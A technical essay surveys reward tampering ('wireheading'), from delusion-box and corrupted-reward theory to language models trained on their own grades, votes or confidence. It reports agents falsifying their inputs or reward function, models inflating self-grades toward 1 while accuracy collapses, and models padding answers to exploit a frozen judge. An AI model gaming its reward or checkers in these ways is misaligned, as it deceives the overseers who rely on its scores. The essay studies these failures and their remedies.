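An agent that would never edit its evaluation function may still falsify the function's input. The realistic chess agent refuses the "return 1" command because, with γ at 0.9, its present function assigns 1.5 to that edit and 6 to honest play. But that function only returns the reward that the chess program reports. If the agent doctors the program to report a win after every game, the same function returns 1 each time, for a discounted total of 10. The agent therefore doctors the program and leaves its own code alone for the same reason, because each choice scores higher under its present function.

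### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau modelled this kind of tampering in 2011 with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and runs a program that turns each real observation into the one the agent receives. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. With each action, the agent makes a move in the world and gives the box a new program, so it can show itself any observation it likes. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they score and how they weigh the future.

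The reward-seeking agent finds its reward in its observations, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It has to be confident enough that the box exists. Let P be its credence that it does, and r the average reward it would get honestly. Per step, the two options are worth

using the box: at least P × 1

not using it: at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

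P > 1/(2 − r).

For a chess agent whose honest play earns an average reward of 0.6, the threshold is a credence of 0.71 that the box exists. The calculation favors honest play, because it assumes that without a box, honest play would earn a perfect reward and trying to use the box would earn nothing. If honest play earned 0.6 in either world, a credence above 0.6 would be enough for the agent to try the box. An agent that explores a world with such a box can become almost certain that it is there, so the threshold delays tampering but doesn't prevent it. Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would use the box too.

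The goal-seeking agent gets one point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the point's value. Suppose an honest win at chess takes 11 steps, while using the box to forge a view of checkmate takes one. If the agent gives the forgery a probability P of working, the forgery is worth at least P/2 and the honest win at most 1/2,048. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/1,024.

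The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The easiest observations to predict are the ones the agent has arranged itself, such as a blank screen, so a goal of accurate prediction need not keep it learning about the world. The agent also makes fewer mistakes learning that the box exists than it would learning how the rest of a complicated world works. Once it thinks the box probably exists, it programs the box to show a predictable sequence and stops learning about anything else.

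The reward-seeker can forge only the reward and leave the rest of each observation alone, so it still sees the world. The other two have to forge the observations themselves, so they no longer see it. This is a problem for a prediction-seeker that can be harmed, because it can't watch for danger without making prediction errors.

### An agent that gains nothing by deceiving itself

The fourth agent seeks knowledge. It starts with a set of candidate worlds, each with a probability, and its utility is higher the more of that probability its observations have ruled out by some distant step. Suppose a chess agent of this kind thinks its opponent follows one of eight equally likely strategies, which leaves it 3 bits short of certainty. If only four of those strategies would have produced the opponent's next move, seeing that move leaves it 2 bits short. If the agent instead uses the box to show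 itself a move, it knows beforehand what it will see, whichever strategy the opponent follows, so the forged move rules out no strategies and doesn't increase its utility.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the AI research institute MIRI, Orseau said that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", whereas rewards easily can. Orseau suspected that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

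The data processing inequality leads to the same conclusion. An input that the agent writes itself depends only on the agent's internal state, S, so it carries no information about the world, W, beyond what is already in S. The knowledge-seeker is in effect rewarded for I(W; E | S), the information about W that an observation E adds to S, and this is zero for any observation the agent makes up. This is the clearest theoretical case of a self-computed score that stays informative under optimization pressure, because the agent can score high only by taking in information from outside.

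Two things weaken this case. First, Ring and Orseau offer an argument rather than a full proof, and they conclude only that the agent won't use the box consistently. The argument concerns a version of the agent whose forecasts are already correct, though they expect a version that is still learning to behave similarly. Second, and more importantly, the argument covers only input tampering. A hedonistic knowledge-seeker could still replace its evaluation function with "return 1", and then it would have no reason to seek knowledge.

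The knowledge-seeker also has a reason to stay alive, since it can't learn if something replaces its code with a simpleton's. But it doesn't become a pure survival agent, as the reward-seeker can, because it still has to seek information even when its code is intact.

### Surprise and information gain

The 2011 knowledge-seeker measures knowledge by how improbable its observations were, which works only in a deterministic world, where an improbable observation always rules something out. In a world with random noise, an observation can be improbable without teaching the agent anything. Orseau conceded in the MIRI interview that this agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes software for testing such agents, calls them "hooked on noise".

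Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected the flaw by scoring information gain. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the definition as

information gain = entropy of the agent's beliefs before the observation − entropy afterwards.

Surprise, by contrast, is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the agent gave to the observation. That probability reflects both the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in and the randomness within each world, and learning can reduce only the uncertainty. An agent that knows a coin is fair still gets one bit of surprise from every toss.

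| Observation | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| A toss of a coin that the agent knows is fair | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The first toss of a coin with either two heads or two tails, each equally likely | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Any later toss of the same coin | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A result that the agent wrote itself | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A surprise-seeker prefers the fair coin, which gives 1 bit of surprise on every toss. It would also use a delusion box that could draw random numbers, because it couldn't predict the output, even of a program it had written. An agent that values information gain instead would ignore both. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent doesn't treat noise as information, that it avoids traps it could never escape, and that it learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take.

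Such an agent won't do an assigned job. A knowledge-seeking chess player might give away its queen to see how the opponent responded, and it would lose interest in an opponent that it fully understood, whether or not it was winning. Hibbard set knowledge-seekers aside for roughly this reason, as too specialised for the variety of agents that people will want to build. BayesExp, an algorithm that Aslanides and colleagues describe, pursues reward most of the time and switches to seeking information whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold. But when it pursues reward, it is an ordinary reward-seeker, and nothing in the design would keep it away from a delusion box.

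### Scoring the world instead of the report

A designer who wants good chess needs an agent that cares about the board. Hibbard proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its observations and its own actions, and then scores the state of the world according to the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z).

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the model, and z is one possible course of events inside the model, including things the agent can't see. Hibbard's example is dogs that were out of sight and silent as he wrote. He inferred that they were resting in the kitchen, and that inference made him content about them. By the same logic, if a chess agent tampers with the chess program, its model includes the tampering and still shows the agent losing, so the false report doesn't raise its utility.

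Hibbard analyzed two small artificial worlds. In the first, the agent can see a switch that holds its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point whenever its action matches the switch's position at the next step, and it can overwrite its own view of the switch. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its view, it has to guess and averages 0.5, so it keeps watching. In the second world, the agent has to infer a variable it never sees directly, and it again does better with a clear view.

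Hibbard acknowledges that his two examples are not a general proof, and they depend on the agent needing new information. If the world were deterministic, an agent with an accurate model could work out everything in advance. It would gain nothing by falsifying its observations, but it would also have no reason to keep them accurate.

The harder problem is that the designer has to say what the agent should value before the agent has learned its model of the world. Hibbard imagines a specification such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent later matches to a structure in its model. The agent may find no match, or it may choose the wrong structure. If it matched "winning" to the chess program's record of results instead of the results themselves, it would again be scoring the record. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a formal example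 of this failure. The sensor is part of the world, so a utility function defined on the state of the world can still assign its maximum to any state in which the sensor is stuck at 1.

### Rewards as evidence about a goal

Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning so that the designer would not have to specify the goal. The designer sends rewards as usual, but the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise that function. Everitt and Hutter use "wireheading" to mean only input tampering.

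Treating reward as evidence about the designer's goal does not by itself stop an agent from tampering with its reward sensor. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that its designer wants it to win and a 1/3 chance that the designer wants it to lose. A loss is worth −1 if the designer wants wins and 1 if the designer wants losses. Now the agent considers losing on purpose with its reward sensor stuck at 1. It would take a reward of 1 after a loss as proof that the designer wants losses, so it values the plan at 1. The plan manipulates the agent's evidence to support the goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this kind always gives an action the same value as an ordinary reward-seeker would.

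Their solution is a constraint on the agent's actions. For any state s, the agent has two forecasts of the reward r. One, B(r | s), is its prediction of what the sensor will show. The other, C(r | s), is what the sensor ought to show given the agent's present beliefs about the goal. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward and every state to which the action might lead. With the sensor stuck at 1, the first forecast gives a reward of 1 after a loss a probability of 1, and the second gives it 1/3. The forecasts disagree, so the constraint forbids the plan. The agent may still lose honestly, but this is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the draw.

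Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the agent's calculation no longer includes the reward and depends only on the states an action leads to and the agent's present beliefs about the goal. The agent can still learn, but it can't choose an action that it expects to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Taping a picture of milk in front of your eyes first would violate the constraint.

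They also tested the idea in a toy model with five situations and four sensor settings, one of which always showed the maximum reward of 3. The reward-seeker chose that setting every time. The constraint usually left the other agent with only the accurate setting.

The method is attractive because nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering. However, it requires the two forecasts to agree wherever the sensor is accurate, and it isn't obvious how to build an agent that meets this requirement. Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating one forecast against the other in a few states where the designer is sure that the sensor is accurate. Two well-chosen states were enough in the toy model. The method therefore depends on a little evidence that the agent has had no chance to alter. The constraint also lets some tampering through. For example, it allows a sensor stuck at 0 after a draw,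 because both candidate goals predict a reward of 0 there. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences as an open question.

### Which paths lead to the reward

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues brought function change and input tampering into a single framework, with diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first can affect the second. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Two kinds of path cause the trouble:

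action → later reward function → reward

action → what the sensors report → reward

The agent has no such motive if a path is missing, but the presence of a path only makes the motive possible. The diagrams can therefore be used to rule out the motive in a design, but not to confirm it.

Current-reward optimisation deals with changes to the reward function. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t and Θₜ the reward function in place then. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, while a current-reward agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), using the function in place at step k to evaluate every future state. The same change turns a hedonistic agent into a realistic or an ignorant one, depending on its foresight.

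In the paper's running example, a designer wants an agent to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can get this corrected by walking past the user. It can also step on tiles that change what the function rewards. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make the function reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects everything. A current-reward agent with foresight avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks. One without foresight has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds, as the designer wanted. The lack of foresight that could wreck a Mars rover is useful here. Everitt and colleagues conclude that whether an agent should have foresight depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let people change it. They cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning,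 a common training algorithm, may naturally lack this foresight, and that some variants of SARSA, another algorithm, may have it.

Neither version protects the sensors. In a second example, the reward function counts the diamonds in the camera's view, and the agent can raise the count by sticking pictures of diamonds on the lens. One remedy is a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history and gives reward only if the agent has taken exactly the right steps. Such a function exists whenever some fixed procedure reliably does the task, but a designer who knew that procedure could program the agent to follow it.

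The more practical remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs. But the agent could then tamper with the model that holds those beliefs. Suppose one version of the model records 90% confidence in a win as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version records it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes the first number as confidence in a win would now reward losing. Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent judge the future by both its current model and its current reward function, and ignore how later changes to either would affect its actions. Under their assumptions, such an agent has no motive to tamper with either. But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain reward from beliefs that are misinterpreted. The agent's observations also have to reveal, at least sometimes, whether it has done the task.

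The diagrams also have a practical implication for sensors. If an agent sees through the same camera as its reward function, covering the lens blocks the view it needs to plan. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes this drawback and so strengthens the motive to tamper, unless the second camera is out of the agent's reach. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they try to remove the motive.

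An agent that learns its goal from a user can also gain reward by influencing that user. To prevent this, the agent could instead pursue the goal the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Talking the user into an easier goal would then gain it nothing, because the user never hears the argument in that imagined history. However, the agent may ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it in the imagined history.

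### When any reward might be false

All these remedies assume some reliable connection between what the agent observes and what the designer wants. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) examined what an agent can achieve without that connection. In their model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ for any reason. The agent may have hijacked the reward channel, or the channel may have an innocent fault, as when a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower.

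Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose that in one world the designer wants the chess agent to win and the reward is honest. In a second world, the designer wants it not to win and the channel reverses every reward. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it plays the same way in both. If it wins 60% of its games, it earns a true reward of 0.6 per game in the first world and 0.4 in the second. These rewards always add up to 1, so doing better in one world means doing worse in the other. Therefore, if every true reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, no policy's worst-case shortfall can be less than half that of the worst policy.

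As Everitt and colleagues say, this isn't surprising, because unlimited corruption removes any link between the observed reward and the true one. The theorem also doesn't apply to the knowledge-seeker, because that agent isn't trying to learn anybody's goal. Their second result is more troubling for value learning. They assumed that at most two states were corrupt, that the agent could move freely and stay in any state, and that high true rewards were plentiful. Even then, with n states at risk, an agent could in the worst case lose an average of 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.9 out of a possible 1 when n is ten.

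This holds for an agent that uses rewards only as evidence about the true reward, with almost any starting beliefs. After exploring, it settles in the state that looks best, which may be a corrupt one. Everitt and Hutter had avoided this problem a year earlier by assuming that rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with them, but that assumption fails for the robot in the shower.

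One partial remedy is to optimise less hard. The agent can pick at random from all the states with a high observed reward instead of going to the one with the highest. If a hundred states qualify and two of them are corrupt, it ends up in a corrupt one 2% of the time. This helps only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

The other remedy changes where the evidence comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so if a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the agent has no other evidence to correct it. With decoupled feedback, the agent can also learn about a state while in other states, for example by watching an expert avoid it, reading stories about it, or receiving a person's careful evaluation of it. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can determine the true reward of every state, provided it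 can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With two corrupt states, observations from five different states are enough, because at least three will be correct and agree with each other. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the average loss of an agent that maximises expected true reward shrinks towards zero.

The vote works only if the corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the evidence. A broken sensor in the shower meets this condition. But a supervisor who misjudges a certain kind of chess position will misjudge it wherever the agent is, so a unanimous vote will confirm the mistake.

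## Language models rewarded by their own judgments

A language model that supervises its own training may consistently misjudge one kind of answer. Each training step also changes its judgments, because the same parameters produce both its judgments and its answers.

Researchers have tried several ways to get a reward from the model itself. The model can write a grade for each of its answers. It can also answer the same question many times and earn a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. Or the training code can measure the model's confidence as it writes. None of these methods needs an answer key, which is useful because many tasks don't have one.

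### A model that grades itself

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports the simplest experiment of this kind. It begins with a lemma about an agent whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on what it observes. Suppose one action, available in every state, always brings an observed reward of 1, while working on the task brings at most r on average, with r below 1. Repeating the first action forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), the same ceiling that the chess agent reached with "return 1". Working on the task once and then doing whatever is best is worth at most

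r + γ/(1 − γ).

The first total is larger by at least 1 − r, so tampering is strictly better in every state, however patient the agent is.

When a model grades itself, it outputs an answer and a grade, and the grade is the reward. Tampering then means writing any answer at all and grading it 1. The lemma describes the best policy for such an agent but doesn't prove that training will find it. Training can still move toward that policy without any foresight, because each update strengthens whatever got more reward, and a grade of 1 is more reward than a grade of 0.6. The lemma has an exception when the model never gets a problem wrong, because honest grades are then also 1 and inflating them adds no reward.

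The researchers trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. They compared three conditions:

- Control: the model only answers, and an outside check determines the reward.
- Honest: the model also grades itself, but the reward still comes from the outside check.
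- Selfgrade: the model grades itself and receives the grade as its reward.

The prompts were the same in the Honest and Selfgrade conditions, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade counted.

When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to nearly 1 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 for self-graded summaries, but by about 0.20 for film reviews. The paper suggests that grade inflation is worse on ambiguous tasks because honest work is likely to earn less reward on them, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

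In the Honest condition, where the grades didn't count toward the reward, the model was still overconfident on summaries. The gap was about 0.55, though it was near zero or negative on the other two tasks. Part of this may come from the outside check, which measured how much a summary's wording overlapped with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words would score well below 1. Taking the grade out of the reward removes the incentive to inflate it, but doesn't make it accurate, because a given answer earns the same reward whatever grade the model gives it.

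Llama mostly abandoned the task in the Selfgrade condition, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The paper warns, though it did not test this, that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect their reward, for example to influence whether people deploy the models.

### Voting for the favourite

A majority-vote reward is harder to manipulate, since the model never states its own score. The model answers a problem many times, the training code treats the most common final answer as correct, and each answer that matches it earns 1. This is reasonable because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. But the vote measures only agreement, so the model can raise its reward by being right more often or just by being more consistent.

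He and colleagues derive what this reward does to a single problem. Let p be the probability of the winning answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If the reward stayed fixed and training continued until it reached the best policy, the new probability would be

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Training multiplies the winning answer's probability by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1. With β = 1, the factor is e, or about 2.72. Suppose the model gives only two answers to a problem, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and the more common one is wrong.

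| Step | Probability of the wrong answer, which is also the average reward | Accuracy | Reward variance, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 45% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 23% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 4% | 0.04 |

If the more common answer were right, the same calculation would raise accuracy from 55% to 96%. The reward would rise from 0.55 to 0.96 in both cases, so a designer who saw only the reward couldn't tell the two cases apart. The training signal eventually fades as the variance shrinks, but by then a model whose more common answer was wrong has almost stopped giving the right one.

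Real training makes one small update after each vote, so it moves only part of the way from one row to the next. He et al. prove that the model converges on the answer that was most probable at the start if that answer keeps winning the vote and each update raises its probability. That answer is less certain to keep winning when the vote is close. With fifteen attempts, an answer with a probability of 0.45 would win the first vote about 35% of the time, so luck could decide which answer the model ends up with.

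A small model was also trained on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward instead of a vote. Its preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it kept its original preferred answer and became more confident in it.

A model that trains on many problems can win every vote even more simply, by giving the same answer to every problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give the example of answering "0" to every maths problem. Their alternative reward also scores the reasoning. At each step, the training code checks which candidate answer the model considers most likely, and the reward is higher if the reasoning points to the model's final answer early and consistently. With this reward, a small Llama model scored 51.2% on a maths benchmark, compared with 51.8% after training on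 correct answers.

However, this doesn't fully solve the problem, because if every attempt ends in "0", there is no other answer for the reasoning to point to, and it looks perfectly consistent. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for less predictable reasoning, partly because they expect the model's answers to become more alike during training.

### Rise, then fall

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed something close to the "0" strategy in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with majority-vote rewards, using 16 problems per step and 32 answers per problem. For comparison, they also trained the same model with correct answers, and they tested both versions on separate competition problems.

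The votes worked well at first, with peak accuracy on all three training sets about double that of the original model. On two of the sets, this was about as good as training with correct answers. On the third, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with correct answers kept improving it. The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The model had started to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. One of the easier sets led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data, so the good result there depended partly on when training stopped.

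He and colleagues compared majority vote and four measures of confidence as rewards for another small Qwen model. Performance rose and then fell with all five. Tuning the settings changed when performance fell, but even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The type of failure depended on the reward. One reward was the product of the probabilities of all the words in an answer. Each extra word lowers that product, so the model's answers became very short. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per word, and the model began to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with majority voting or a confidence measure called self-certainty declined more slowly.

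Rahman and colleagues found that a model's earlier training strongly affects how well it learns from its own judgments. Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting they tried, and majority voting brought lasting improvement only for Qwen models with extra mathematical training. A general-purpose Qwen model improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. A small Llama model learned from votes only after the researchers trained it on written-out reasoning. Training it on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help. Adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the reasoning examples increased the gains.

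*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards and describes a majority-vote run, much like the worked example above, in which the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward rose. In another study in the survey, the damage didn't show in single-attempt accuracy, which stayed the same or improved even though three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. This can happen if a model becomes more reliable on problems it already tended to get right, which makes up for the ones it can no longer solve.

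The early gains from votes could also partly reflect knowledge that almost any training would have brought out. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. In one of those 44, completely random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The same model could complete 54.6% of that test's problems from the first 60% of their text, which suggests that it had seen them before. Shafayat and colleagues used this model on different tests, but according to the survey, one of those is contaminated too.

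But this can't explain every gain. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards severely damaged another Qwen model, while confidence rewards improved it. They also tested OLMo-2, whose training data are public. Its accuracy on a maths test rose from 30.2% to 37.2% when it was rewarded for confidence, and to 37.4% when it was rewarded for correct answers.

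### Confidence as a target or a comparison

Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as the reward. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the whole answer:

self-certainty = average of KL(U ‖ p) over the tokens in the answer.

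Here p is the model's probability distribution for the next token, U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability, and KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The score is zero if p equals U.

There are two ways to train on this score. The direct way is to adjust the parameters to raise self-certainty itself. The relative way uses GRPO with self-certainty as the reward, so each answer's advantage, A, depends on how its self-certainty compares with that of the model's other answers to the same problem. The two methods push the parameters in these directions:

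direct: the gradient of self-certainty

relative: A × the gradient of log(probability of the answer)

The direct method follows the gradient of the model's score, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the score fastest. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. The model can always raise the score by becoming more confident in whatever it writes, so this method trains the judge to be lenient. The relative method treats the scores as fixed numbers and makes the answers with higher scores more likely. Becoming equally more confident in every answer wouldn't change how the scores compare, so general leniency isn't rewarded. The judge still changes because it shares its parameters with the writer, but the update isn't designed to change it.

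In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the relative method was stable. It raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on a maths test from 54.4% to 61.2%, while training with correct answers raised it to 63.6%. The relative method also raised the model's score on a programming test from 9.3% to 15.3%, which training with correct maths answers did not improve.

These runs were fairly short. At 128 problems per update, one pass through the 7,500 training problems took about 59 updates. Longer runs by other researchers with the same reward ended in collapse. Zhao and colleagues' recipe also failed at first on larger models. The 7-billion-parameter model solved a problem and then started on an unrelated one. This worsened with training until the researchers simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more answers. Making the reward relative seems to delay the drift rather than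 prevent it.

Another idea is to freeze the judge so that training can't change it. Zhao and colleagues scored answers with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the model in training began to exploit this judge by ending each answer with an extra problem that it had already solved. This raised its score, but accuracy collapsed. A judge that changed along with the model wasn't exploited this way in the same test.

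Freezing worked much better for Shafayat and colleagues. They had the original model vote on all the problems before training, then used those answers as fixed labels. Training was stable and improved the model about as much as continually updated votes did. Freezing probably worked better here because only one answer to each problem matches a fixed label. Padding a response or giving the same answer to every problem can't make a wrong answer match, whereas a frozen confidence score can be high for text that has nothing to do with the problem.

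### How wrong votes can still teach

In practice, majority voting can help even when most of the labels are wrong, although the calculation with two answers suggests it would fail on problems where the model is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zuo and colleagues in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

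Both figures are possible because wrong answers are usually scattered. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 16 times. It gives one wrong answer twice and 14 other wrong answers once each. The repeated answer wins the vote, so the label is wrong. But the other 14 answers are also wrong and correctly earn 0, so 14 of the 16 rewards, or 87.5%, are right. When the label is correct, all the rewards are right. If 37% of problems have a correct label and the rest look like this one, the share of correct rewards is

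0.37 × 100% + 0.63 × 87.5% ≈ 92%.

This figure overstates how well the vote works. If each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward, the two copies of the winning answer get +0.875 each and the others get −0.125 each. The winning answer is wrong, so training on this problem makes only a wrong answer more likely. The 92% also depends on the wrong answers differing from one another. In the earlier example, where the model gave only two answers and preferred the wrong one, every reward was wrong. As a model's answers become more alike, its rewards become about as unreliable as its labels. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of He and colleagues' runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the average reward rose.

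In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain more fully why voting works. A training step adds up the gradients from a batch of problems and applies the total to one set of parameters. In their measurements, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. A wrong label therefore hardly affects its own problem, and the harm depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels point in the same direction.

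Gradient errors from different problems mostly cancel out if they don't share a direction. Going from 10 problems to 1,000 makes the useful part of the update about 100 times larger, provided the correct gradients share a direction. The total of errors in unrelated directions becomes only about 10 times larger, because it grows with the square root of the number of problems. If the errors share a direction, their total grows as fast as the useful part, and a larger batch doesn't help.

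Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same answers. They compared each update with the one from correct labels, using the cosine of the angle between the two. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated directions, and −1 opposite directions. The table shows their estimates for one small Qwen model. The estimates are corrected for sampling noise, so they can slightly exceed 1.

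| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, about 20% flipped according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, about 30% flipped according to answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | Not applicable | 0.97 |
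| Answer length alone | Not applicable | −0.42 |

Random errors did not harm the direction of the update, but the same number of errors that followed a rule ruined it. Majority voting had a cosine of about 1 on all five models tested. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems. Self-certainty has a small bias because it favours confident answers on every problem. On two Llama models, this bias lowered its cosine to between 0.76 and 0.79.

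This explains how a model can learn from wrong votes. It also means that the two-answer calculation applies only to a problem that the model trains on alone. In a varied batch, training on the other problems can pull the model towards the right answer. After 20 steps of training with votes, the same model's majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 difficult test problems where it had been wrong before, even though the model had not trained on those problems.

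However, two updates can point in nearly the same direction and still lead to different results over time. On a test of 500 problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps of training with votes, and to 84.5% after 20 steps with correct answers. The errors also accumulated slightly faster over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues tracked than if they had been unrelated from one step to the next. Nine steps may be too few to show a collapse, which took hundreds of steps in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment but only about 40 for one Llama model that He and colleagues trained.

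The same theory suggests why collapse could eventually occur. Once a model starts giving the same answer to many different problems, its errors share a direction and no longer cancel. Wilson and colleagues did not study this stage, so this explanation is a plausible extension of their result, though they do expect voting to fail where a model has widely shared misconceptions.

### Where self-judged rewards work

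He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. They then trained on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, every label was wrong, but the model's scores on two separate competition tests had improved.

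This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' warning that errors can accumulate when a model sees the same problems repeatedly, since the model saw each of the 32 problems hundreds of times. It probably settled quickly on one answer to each problem, right or wrong, so the training signal disappeared before the errors could damage its general ability. In support of this, the model moved only about half as far from its starting point when trained on 32 problems as on 512. Its wrong answers to those 32 problems remained, though, so "stable" means only that the model kept its general ability.

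In test-time training, a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers. Zuo and colleagues used it to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a 30-problem competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. The original model can achieve some of that improvement without training if it answers each question many times and the most common answer is used. Shafayat and colleagues found that training brought only a limited gain over this method. For nearly every question, their model also ended up giving the same answer on every attempt, but these answers differed between questions and many were correct.

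Training on easy problems is also safer. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the one-third of DAPO problems where the original model's answers agreed most often, a selection that requires no answer key. Training on these problems remained stable for three passes through the data and worked about as well as training on the full set with correct answers. Majority answers are much more reliable on easier problems. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, they were wrong on about 26% of the problems in a standard maths test and 73% of those in a difficult competition.

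He and colleagues also propose using collapse to test how suitable a model is for further training. They trained seven models with majority votes under deliberately harsh settings and recorded how many steps it took for fewer than 1% of the rewards to be correct. This ranged from 14 to 195 steps, and the models that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as ordinary training. He and colleagues say that it needs no correct answers, but this is hard to reconcile with their definition of collapse, which depends on how many rewards are correct.

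A model can judge its own work more usefully when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues trained two small models on a number puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. The accuracy of these judgments fell at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checker, but then recovered to just over 50%. The share of puzzles it actually solved kept rising throughout.

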